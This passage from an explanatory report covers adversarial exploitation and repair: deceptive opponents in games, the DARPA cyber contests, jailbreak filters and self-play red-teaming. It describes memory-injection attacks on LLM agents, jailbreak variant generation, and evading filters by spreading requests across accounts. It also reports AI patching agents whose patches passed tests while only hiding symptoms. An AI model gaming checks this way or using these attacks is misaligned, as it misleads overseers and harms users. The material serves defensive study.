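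The preparation can also take a long time. In one game that Ahmadi and colleagues constructed, the deceiver has only five moves and cannot earn anything before round 12,901, so a developer who tested the learner for 10,000 rounds would find nothing wrong.

Outside zero-sum games, low regret protects a player less. Regret compares the player's result with what other strategies would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, but the opponent might have moved differently if the player had. Earlier work cited by Ahmadi and colleagues showed that in some of these games, an opponent can earn more by manipulating certain low-regret learners, including Hedge, than by openly committing to any strategy. In a negotiation, for example, such a learner can get a poor deal and still have almost no regret.

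### Profiting from a model that may be wrong

Libratus avoided most of this problem by looking for equilibrium play instead of modelling its opponents, but this meant giving up extra winnings it could have made from weak opponents. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a common way to exploit such opponents, in which a program plays an equilibrium strategy for a while, counts what the opponent does, and then switches to the best response. A deceptive opponent can mislead the program during the count and then play differently.

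The switch is dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They computed an approximate best response to each of seven poker programs, then played every response against all seven and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. Each response beat the program it was made for, but most lost to most of the others. For example, the response made for A60, a weak program, beat it by 2,170 mbb/hand, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand, but every response made for a different opponent lost to A60.

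To make their responses sturdier, Johanson and colleagues assumed that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. They suggest p = 0.75 for someone who has studied an old version of an opponent's program and expects the new version to play three quarters of its hands the same way.

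In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Ann's model is that her opponent always throws paper. For p below 1/3, her restricted Nash response is to throw all three signs equally often. For p between 1/3 and 2/3, she should throw scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. On average, this wins 2/3 of a point per round if the model is right and loses at most 1/3 if it is wrong. Above 2/3, she should throw only scissors, which raises the win from 2/3 to a full point but triples the possible loss from 1/3 to a full point.

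The tradeoff was even better in poker. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response could be exploited for at most about 100 mbb/hand in a simplified version of the game. The table shows the results for A60.

| Strategy | Result against A60 (mbb/hand) | Worst result against the other seven | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
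| CFR5 (near equilibrium) | 93 | 0 | 56 |

Johanson and colleagues also prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model. But they do not prove that the model is accurate or that p is right. A patient deceiver can influence both by behaving as the model predicts until the program relies on it.

Building the model also took far more data than a match provides. Johanson and colleagues typically watched an opponent play 5 million hands, and they needed about 1 million for a reasonable response. They therefore prepared four responses in advance and let a learning algorithm choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. This player won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two programs that they had not used to prepare the responses. A player that chose among ordinary best responses did poorly. Choosing among prepared responses is much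 faster than working out a new one during the match, but the prepared responses have to suit the opponents the player actually faces.

More recent programs learn to exploit weak play without a separate model of each opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports that, in two very small poker games, such a program won more than a baseline program against every deliberately weak opponent tested. In the larger game, it also came close to breaking even against equilibrium play. That result is a useful check on the program's basic strength, but it doesn't show how the program would do against an opponent trying to mislead it, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to mislead learners.

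### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The player in *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) tracks how much the opponent has given away through mistakes and never risks more than what remains of that amount. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that exploiting opponents always puts the value of the game at risk, but later disproved this.

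An opponent's move counts as a mistake, or gift, only if it does worse against an equilibrium strategy than another move would have. In rock-paper-scissors, every sign breaks even on average against a player who throws all three equally often, so no opponent ever makes a gift. Even an opponent who throws paper 20 times in a row gives Ann nothing to gamble with, so under this rule she keeps throwing the signs evenly, and the trap with the 100-point round fails.

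In a version of the game with a fourth sign, a dud that loses to the other three, Ann's account rises from 0 to 1 if her opponent throws a dud while she is playing evenly. She can then throw scissors for a round, at the risk of losing a point. If the opponent throws paper, her account rises to 2 and she can continue. If the opponent throws rock, it falls to 0 and she goes back to playing evenly. Whatever happens, she can expect to finish no worse than if she had played evenly throughout. Libratus used much the same accounting within a single hand.

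Ann has to record in the account what her strategy earns on average against each of the opponent's moves, not her actual winnings, which also depend on luck. Lucky wins and unlucky losses cancel out over many matches between equal players. If Ann gambled away her lucky wins, she would have nothing to offset her unlucky losses and would fall behind.

This rule has the strongest guarantee of the methods for exploiting opponents, but it needs the most knowledge. Ann has to know the value of the game and an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit poker or Go. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst result the player's starting strategy could suffer, and guarantee only that the player will do no worse than that. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also relaxes the standard, on the grounds that in a large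 game even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone is usually exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a check in which the program builds a cautious model from the evidence so far, computes a response and certifies it before playing it.

All of these methods need a reliable figure for the most a strategy can lose. In a small poker game, a computer can calculate it. For KataGo, the only way anyone found to estimate it was to train an adversary, and before 2022 most people would have guessed far too low. If the figure is too low, a method that keeps a running total of how much it can safely risk can lose heavily while the total still looks safe.

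### Hostile users, planted memories and forgetting

A system that learns from the public has even weaker guarantees, because conversation has no equilibrium strategy and no agreed score. The best-known failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users flooded it with abuse, Tay posted racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Learning explains only part of this failure, because users got some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words. Still, much of Tay's input came from the people who most wanted to shape its behaviour.

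Language-model agents that consult written records of past tasks can have a similar problem even if their weights don't change. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong et al., 2025) showed that an attacker with no access to an agent's files could often get it to store misleading records just by sending it ordinary requests. Those records then affected how the agent handled other people's requests. This is harder to deal with than the trap set for Ann, because she at least knew which opponent had taught her the lesson. An agent that serves many users would need to record where each memory came from and decide how far to trust it.

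Learning something new can also undo an earlier repair. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on one task can damage its performance on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When repairing KataGo, Tseng and colleagues guarded against this by keeping most of its training on ordinary games. If an attacker could influence a system's training data, a long run of unrelated examples might bring back an old weakness.

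Remembering everything also has a drawback. Suppose an opponent throws paper for 1,000 rounds and then switches to rock. If Ann's tally covers the whole contest and she changes her answer only when another sign takes the lead, she will lose 1,001 rounds before she stops throwing scissors. If her tally covers only the last ten rounds, she will lose six. But within a few more rounds she will have forgotten the paper too, and the opponent can start again. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if a learner of the kind they study remembers only a fixed number of moves, an attacker can repeat one cycle of moves forever and earn nearly as much per round as with the best possible plan.

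## Repairing systems while they are under attack

Libratus could compute its repairs overnight, while nobody was playing. A bank's website has to keep running during repairs, which may slow it down, break something else or show attackers where the flaw was. On August 4, 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, a contest whose rules reproduced these problems. Seven computers ran copies of the same flawed programs. Each attacked its rivals' copies and patched its own, and no human could help once play began.

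### What a patch cost

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official contest archive, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or about one every six minutes. The organisers kept about 15 programs in play at a time and used 82 in all. Each program provided a small network service and contained a flaw that its author had planted. To prove an attack worked, a machine had to crash a rival's service in a precisely controlled way or read four bytes of secret data from it.

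Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring system they helped to design. For each service in each round, a machine earned

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the service failed tests of its normal functions or used too much memory or time. Security was 2 if every attack on the service failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the machine broke into through that service. A fully available service therefore earned at least 200 points if no rival broke into it and at least 100 if one did.

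Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, which set its availability to 0. Because the score was the product of three factors, the machine also lost any points for attacking rivals through that service during the round. A patch could add up to 5% to the program's running time or memory use without penalty, but beyond that the score fell quickly.

Suppose attackers are already getting into a service. Without a patch, the service earns 100 points a round. With a patch, it earns nothing for one round and 200 points in each round after that, so the patch breaks even after two rounds. If the patch also halved availability, the service would earn only 100 points in each later round and would never recover the points it lost in the first.

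Patching before any attack is harder to justify, because it costs 200 points for certain. A machine that waits loses those 200 points only if an attack succeeds, plus 100 for each round it takes to respond. If the chance of a successful attack is p and the response takes d rounds, patching early is better when

p × (200 + 100d) > 200

Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. If p is 20/82, patching early is worthwhile only when the machine would otherwise need more than six rounds, or over half an hour, to respond. Price and colleagues likewise conclude that machines would have scored more by patching only after a successful attack. But the danger may have been greater, since early patches may have blocked attacks that would have worked on the original programs.

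*The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) estimates from the published data that a machine that did nothing would have finished third with 258,500 points, behind the winner, Mayhem (270,042), and the runner-up, Xandra (262,036). The other five machines attacked and patched for nine hours and scored less. The estimate has the same limitation as the figure of 20, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked on a machine that never patched.

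On the day of the final, DARPA (2016) quoted the program's manager, Mike Walker, as saying that it had given "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed defence was possible. The claim is fair about speed, since the machines found flaws and installed patches within minutes. But most of the machines lost more than they gained by attacking and patching in this way.

### Broken patches and watchful rivals

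Some of that loss came from bad repairs. At least two teams seriously slowed their own services with faulty replacements. One machine patched only after a successful attack, which was close to the best strategy. But at the last minute its makers had removed the code for dealing with poor availability, so it left patches in place that had reduced a service's availability to zero.

Another machine replaced all but three of its services, whether or not anyone had broken into them, and restored the original program whenever a replacement scored badly on availability. Sometimes availability had dropped because an unrelated service on the same computer was using up the processor, so the machine removed a good patch.

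Rivals could also make diagnosis harder. After scoring, one team's attacks left the target running an endless loop, which could slow its other services too. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this tactic changed the scores.

While a patched service was offline, every rival could download the new version and study it. The organisers wanted rivals to have a chance to find flaws that a patch had left or introduced, but they found no case of anyone exploiting a new flaw introduced by accident. Teams also planted flaws in their patches on purpose. One added an obvious weakness that analysis tools could reach but that the program could never reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, though no machine ended up running one of these back-doored programs.

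The performance limits were meant to encourage machines to fix the actual flaw instead of adding general protections to the whole program. The organisers had added a large block of dummy data and some needless calculation to each program so that small changes wouldn't look like big slowdowns. Some teams found out before the final that they could delete this padding and use the room it freed under the limits for general protections.

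### How Mayhem chose its patches

ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, built Mayhem. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, its co-founder Brumley (2018) describes how Mayhem decided what to install. When Mayhem received a program, it generated tests that recorded how the original behaved, then prepared several replacements. Some had general hardening, which adds safety checks throughout a program whether or not a flaw is known. Others also had patches for particular flaws Mayhem had found. Mayhem reran its tests on every version and compared their speed and memory use.

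A separate set of decision rules then chose whether to install any of the patches. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless that program appeared to be under attack. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, Brumley explains that his team worked to keep the overhead of most patches between 0 and 5% so that this trade-off between security and performance would arise less often.

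KataGo's developers could easily repair a known weakness but struggled to find the next one. Mayhem, by contrast, sometimes had a repair ready for a known flaw, but there was still good reason not to use it.

After round 40, Mayhem stopped submitting anything, and the organisers refused to let the team restart it. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round scores shows that Mayhem was then about 11,900 points ahead of an inactive machine, and it finished about 11,500 ahead. For more than half the contest, it scored about as many points as an inactive machine would have, but its early lead was enough to win.

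### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem's prize included a place in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference held the same week. In that tournament, human teams also attack one another's services while defending their own. According to a Tufts University student's slides, the organisers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part, which would have given it a familiar game.

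Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, PPP, had 113,555. According to Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The point totals do not separate attack from repair, so Mayhem might have been better at one than the other.

Brumley describes how members of PPP suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem solved the problem in a fraction of a second. But Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find, and people could invent new ones. Libratus had a similar limit, since it could detect a missing bet size but no other kind of weakness.

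### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nine years later, DARPA ran another automatic repair contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, this time with language models and real open-source software. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The 53 challenges were based on software written in C and Java, and organisers had planted most of the flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

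DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, with the number of planted flaws corrected from 70 to 63. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives the semifinal figures.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
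| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition's records, reports 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

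The systems improved between the two events, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw existed before submitting a patch for it. The final had no such requirement, and three of the seven systems tried to patch flaws they could not trigger. The average time also leaves out the flaws that no team patched, which may have been the hardest.

The average cost per successful task was about $152, but a task could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging a bug report or linking these results, so this is not the average cost of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 distinct flaws, some planted and some real, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. This figure includes the cost of searching for flaws and of several teams repairing the same one, so a single efficient system should spend less per flaw.

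Zhang and colleagues found that reliability mattered as much as skill. Two of the strongest systems stopped working partway through the contest. Another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. One team earned nearly as many points as the winner, Team Atlanta, for proving flaws, but a bug in how its system submitted patches left it with only 14 points for patches, against Team Atlanta's 171. Team Atlanta built up most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped.

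In the contest, three systems also extended a repair beyond the mistakes they had managed to trigger. A program called shadowsocks had the same mistake in five places within one large function, and these systems recognised the pattern and patched all five. A programmer, or a program, can read code and see that two mistakes are the same, whereas KataGo's training never produced a repair that covered every kind of ring.

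### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

A patch in the final had to stop the inputs that triggered the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This was a stronger check than replaying one known attack, but nobody was adapting attacks to the new patches, which rivals could do in 2016.

The teams also ran their own checks before submitting patches. They rebuilt the program, reran the inputs that had crashed it and, in all but one case, ran the project's existing tests. Three systems used a language model to judge whether the patch fixed the root cause. Two briefly tested the patched program on more automatically generated inputs.

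Zhang and colleagues gauged how hard each planted flaw was to repair by giving two simpler patching agents the flaws along with inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming assistant, and a small agent built for security work. Both used a language model from early 2025. Automatic checks missed problems that human reviewers caught. Claude Code's patches passed the checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but reviewers rejected 20 of those patches. The security agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26 of them.

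Many of the bad patches hid the symptom. If a program ran forever on certain inputs, an agent might set an arbitrary limit on the number of steps instead of fixing the loop. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but not the rest, changed what the program did in ways that the tests didn't cover, or introduced new bugs such as a memory leak. A system that relied on its own tests would have counted all of these as successes.

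The agents' language models cost about $340 for the whole experiment, while reviewing the results took two person-weeks, so skilled review was far more expensive than writing the patches. Patch accuracy varied widely among the contest's full systems. Team Atlanta's patches were correct 84% of the time, and those of second-placed Trail of Bits were correct 79% of the time. Two other teams reached only 32% and 23%, largely because each submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges.

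The contest's scoring did little to discourage bad patches. A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its score on a challenge, while a patch lost up to half its value if it arrived late. That may have been sensible in a contest meant to encourage experiments, but the operator of a hospital network would probably weigh speed and error differently.

### From a finished patch to a protected system

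The 45-minute average covers only the time until a system submits its patch. For real software, maintainers then have to review the patch and publish a new version, and users have to install it. If these steps take two weeks, cutting the time to write the patch from two hours to 45 minutes would shorten the total by less than half a percent.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify several obstacles to using the contest systems in ordinary software projects. The systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars or more per challenge, while many maintainers are individuals or small teams who need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Projects also have to arrange access to language models and agree on how patches will get from the AI system to the people who approve them. Even within the contest, faulty patches caused seven of the eight incorrect reports in which teams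 linked their findings together. Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy of automatic patches an open challenge.

Work that seems fast in isolation can also slow down when a system is busy. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes for each flaw because it was handling dozens of challenges at once. Compiling Wireshark, a network analysis program with nearly five million lines of code, took so much of that time that the system failed to patch a flaw one of its agents could repair in a laboratory test.

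These studies measure the time AI systems take to write patches much better than the time patches take to reach users. They suggest that reviewing and installing a patch will often take longer than writing it. Until users install a published patch, it can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Rivals in the Cyber Grand Challenge had a round to study each patch before it took effect, but attackers on the internet may have much longer because some users take months to update.

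### Teaching a filter from one example

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, which removes much of the deployment delay and makes quick repair more attractive. The usual attack on such a model is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. Many companies block these requests with a filter in front of the model, a smaller system that they can retrain without changing the model itself.

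In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well such a filter could adapt after seeing only a few successful attacks. They noted that attackers had publicly broken some advanced defences within hours of release, so they looked for a way to recover quickly instead of trying to block every attack from the start.

The most successful version of their method had four steps:

1. Collect one or more examples of each type of jailbreak that has succeeded.
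2. Have a language model describe the strategy in each example and write similar attacks aimed at other harmful topics, about 1,000 for each type.
3. Retrain the filter on the original examples, the new variants and a large set of harmless requests.
4. Adjust how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, so that it refuses harmless requests about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues tested the retrained filter on six types of jailbreak and three language models. After retraining on one example of each type, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. To imitate attackers changing their methods, the researchers also tested altered versions of each type that the filter had not seen, and it reduced their success rate by a factor of more than 15.

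Most of this gain came from the generated variants. When the filter learned only from the original examples, the attacks in both groups still succeeded 12% of the time on average. Adding 1,000 variants of each type reduced that to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently. A different defence, which searched for telltale patterns of text, did well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones.

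Peng and colleagues' new filter handled altered attacks better than KataGo did after its early training on rings, but the filter's tests were also easier. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, while the Go researchers trained new adversaries against each repaired network. An attacker who can test the filter thousands of times might find a type of request that its training missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it.

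All five defences that Peng and colleagues tested increased the number of harmless requests refused. The increase was minimal for the retrained filter, which also gave the best protection. Peng and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The increase might be larger for users with unusual but innocent questions. Even a small increase can affect many requests. If a service handles ten million harmless requests a day, wrongly refusing an extra 0.1% of them would affect 10,000 requests.

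The method also has to make up for the damage done before the update. If an attack requires a long series of requests, stopping it after the first few may prevent most of the harm. But if a single answer is dangerous enough, updating the filter afterward is too late. Peng and colleagues therefore say that companies should not rely on rapid response alone in such cases. The guarantees for Hedge had the same problem, because they limit a player's average loss but not the harm from one disastrous round.

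### Filters that keep learning

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) later tested whether such filters stay accurate over months of use, training a detector on one month of labelled conversations and testing it on the following nine. The detector became less accurate as successful jailbreaks changed. Having people label new examples every week would solve this but would be expensive, so the researchers regularly retrained the detector on its own labels for new conversations.

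This worked because the attacks changed slowly. At each update, the detector still recognised enough of the new attacks to learn from them. A sudden change would be more dangerous, because the detector might label an unfamiliar attack as harmless and then train itself to let similar ones through.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tries to catch that kind of change by looking for requests unlike those in the filter's training. Its developers found that existing filters could stop as few as 12% of attacks of unfamiliar types. Their system flagged 96% of unfamiliar attacks as unusual, and in a typical case it blocked every test attack of a new type after two updates. A comparable filter took twice as long. But the detection rate doesn't show how many innocent requests the system also flags, and an original question might look unusual.

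Repeated updates can also make a filter worse at handling the data it was first trained on, just as they can erode a Go network's earlier skills. After adapting, the AdaptiveGuard filter had an F1 score of 85% on its original type of data, compared with 80% for the other filter. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AdaptiveGuard preserved its earlier performance better than the other filter did, but it still makes many mistakes.

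*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (August 2026) describes a more automated system, in which three AI agents update a deployed filter whenever the system receives a confirmed report of a new problem. The researchers followed the filter through six updates, during which the threats that appeared included three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content it had not previously covered. The filter has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so retraining it should take fairly little compute.

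The current filter also helps select new examples for its own training. This can focus the update on cases near the border between what it allows and what it blocks. But if the filter has a blind spot, it may discard the examples that would have corrected it. Requiring confirmation before an update reduces the risk of learning from a false report, but it takes time and doesn't help with attacks that nobody reports.

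### How each defender notices an attack

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the best time to patch was after a successful attack, so a machine had to recognise one. A crash was easy to see, but an attack that read four bytes of secret data could leave the service running normally, so the machine had to look for signs of it in network traffic. Rivals could launch up to ten attacks per round on each of its services and lost nothing if these failed, so they could use worthless attacks to hide real ones.

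In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems faced no attackers and looked for flaws themselves, mostly by feeding programs a huge variety of inputs until something went wrong. They could repair a flaw before anyone exploited it, but only if their tools could detect the error it caused. One flaw in a video decoder needed a different error detector from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it properly. Another program, pdfbox, had four planted flaws that no system triggered, so none patched them. In some cases, an easily triggered flaw kept stopping the program before the tests could reach a deeper one.

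Language models are harder to monitor because a successful jailbreak doesn't make anything crash. The system returns an ordinary-looking answer, and the user has every reason not to report it. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, using checks that would be too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. They also suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks. If a company's checks catch only 1% of successful jailbreaks, an attacker can use a new one ten times with about a 90% chance that the checks miss every use. The company may therefore get the single example its filter needs only after the attack has succeeded many times.

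Companies can detect attackers earlier by watching for their search for a weakness, before an attack succeeds. A defence that does this is called stateful, because it remembers earlier requests instead of judging each one separately. If a filter mistakenly blocks one in 1,000 requests from ordinary users, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being blocked three or more times. An account that is blocked that often is worth investigating, even if no attack has succeeded.

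With a million such users, however, this rule would flag about 150 innocent people, some of whom might be researchers or novelists whose work often touches on harmful subjects. Attackers could avoid it by spreading their attempts across many accounts, so the system would also need to compare requests between accounts, which raises privacy concerns. Some attackers could also practise on a public model with similar weaknesses, much as the Go researchers practised on their own copies of KataGo, so the first attempt a company sees may be one that works.

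## Systems that search for their own weaknesses

A defence that learns only from observed attacks cannot stop the first one that works. To prevent such attacks, a system can search for its own weaknesses before an opponent finds them, or its makers can have another AI do so. This report calls either search a self-audit. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge already searched in this way, but they could usually recognise a flaw by the crash it caused. In a game or a conversation, a weakness shows when an opponent exploits it, so the auditor has to create that opponent.

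### Adding the strategy that wins

The double-oracle method creates such opponents one at a time. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), developed it for a robot that has to cross a building while hidden sensors watch for it. An oracle here is any procedure that finds the best response to a known strategy, and the method uses one for each player:

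1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each player, search the full game for the best response to the other player's solution.
4. Add the responses to the lists and go back to step 2. Stop when neither search finds anything new.

Suppose Ann practises rock-paper-scissors against a copy of herself, and both start with only rock on their lists. The solution of this game is for both to throw rock. The best response to rock is paper, which wins a point every round. Adding paper to both lists completes one iteration of the method.

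In the new small game, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so both players always throw paper. The next search finds scissors. With all three signs on the lists, the solution is to throw each a third of the time. No sign beats that mixture on average, so the method stops.

The method stops at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. At that point, each player's best response among all possible strategies is already on the list, and neither player can improve on the solution by switching to another strategy on the list, so neither can gain by changing alone. If the game has a finite number of strategies, the method must eventually reach this point because it would otherwise run out of strategies to add.

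The searches also measure Ann's exploitability, which was 1 with only rock on the list, still 1 with rock and paper, and 0 with all three. Her first repair fixed a real weakness but left her just as exploitable as before.

Rock-paper-scissors is a bad case for the method because the method has to consider every strategy in the game. In the robot problem, it considered a much smaller share. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues' program finished in 47 rounds, so it considered fewer than 50 of the placements. It took about 8 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds.

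### When the search can miss something

The robot's best response to a known mixture of sensor placements is a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve exactly. Nobody can compute an exact best response for Go or most video games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore replaced the exact calculation with training in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They call their method policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

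PSRO keeps a list of players for each side, starting with one that moves at random. In each round, it trains a new neural network to beat a mixture of the opponents on the other side's list, then adds that network to its own side's list. It uses practice games to estimate how the players do against one another, and chooses the next mixture from the results. With 50 networks on each side, there are 2,500 pairings to estimate. Each new network has the same advantage that KataGo's attackers had, because its opponents are frozen while it trains.

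But training may stop short of the best response, and then the guarantee no longer holds. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, whose value is 0,

average winnings of the best opponent found ≤ exploitability

and the two are certain to be equal only if the search is exact. An opponent that wins 0.3 points per round proves that exploitability is at least 0.3. An opponent that wins nothing proves only that this attempt failed.

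The Go attacks show that a failed search for weaknesses can be misleading. An auditor who gave up halfway through the original cyclic adversary's training might have concluded that KataGo's own search made it safe. Tseng and colleagues think that three victims in the nine-round experiment looked robust only because their adversaries had got stuck.

A network trained with PSRO may also learn nothing about a whole region of the game if it practises only against equilibrium strategies that avoid that region. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every opponent on the list at least a small share of the training games, even those that the calculated mixture would leave out. The network still cannot practise against a kind of opponent that no search has produced.

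### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used separate networks to look for weaknesses. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each player chooses one of three races with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), describe a league of 12 networks that trained together for 44 days:

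- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to play the game well. They practised against one another and against past members of the league.
- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

The exploiters didn't have to be good players in general. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of its games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter then went back to its starting weights and looked for another weakness. Nine of the 12 networks were exploiters, and each network had the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the computing power went to exploiters.

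Finding an exploit is not enough if the main agent rarely practises against it. Suppose a main agent always beats 99 members of its league and loses 80% of its games to the last one. Its average win rate is 99.2%, and if it picks opponents at random, it meets its one problem in only 1% of games. AlphaStar's main agents instead chose many of their opponents with a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive number. The 99 easy opponents get a weight of zero, so all the games chosen this way are against the exploiter.

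Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters by training smaller leagues with and without them, using one map and one race. With main agents alone, the best Elo rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A player with that total lead of 284 points should win about 84% of games. Ordinary self-play also reached a high rating, but the program was more likely to lose the ability to beat its own earlier versions.

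These ratings measure strength against a fixed set of test opponents, so they don't show how much a determined opponent could still exploit. In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents improved against opponents held back for testing. Vinyals and colleagues read both results as signs of growing robustness, which seems plausible, but exploiters also do worse when they fail to find remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports that exploiters with set goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which suggests that the original league missed some.

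Human players had little chance to look for AlphaStar's remaining weaknesses. It ranked above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's official server, but it played under anonymous accounts, and its makers stopped one round of testing early when players worked out that they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. The professionals who faced Libratus, by contrast, had 20 days to study it.

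### Blind spots that copies share

Both sides try to win in self-play, but a weakness affects the result only if a game reaches it and the other copy of the program exploits it. Large, vulnerable rings come up naturally in perhaps one of KataGo's games in 1,000 at most, and the attacking copy also rates them as safe, so its evaluation gives it no reason to attack. If it carried out the attack by chance 1% of the time, self-play would punish the mistake in at most one game in 100,000.

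A program can also fail to discover a good strategy because its first attempts are bad. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it uses aircraft clumsily at first, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. It may then be unprepared for an opponent who already does. Vinyals and colleagues first trained every network on records of human games, and penalised it for moving too far from human play, to preserve a range of strategies.

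An independent auditor has different incentives from a system that tests itself. The program that attacked KataGo was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so it could play badly otherwise as long as its trap worked. KataGo's own training would have discouraged this style, since a copy that did not fall into the trap would have won easily.

A second auditor helps more when it differs more from the first. Suppose two auditors each find 70% of a system's weaknesses. If their misses are unrelated, together they overlook 9%. If they have the same blind spots, they overlook 30%, no better than one auditor alone.

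An auditor also needs a reliable way to tell when it has won. The rules of Go determine the winner without relying on either network's judgement. With language models, another model often has to decide whether an answer was harmful. If that judge misses a harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for finding the weakness and the defender gets no signal to repair it.

### One language model on both sides

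In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to attack and defend itself. Their method, Self-RedTeam, is named after red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

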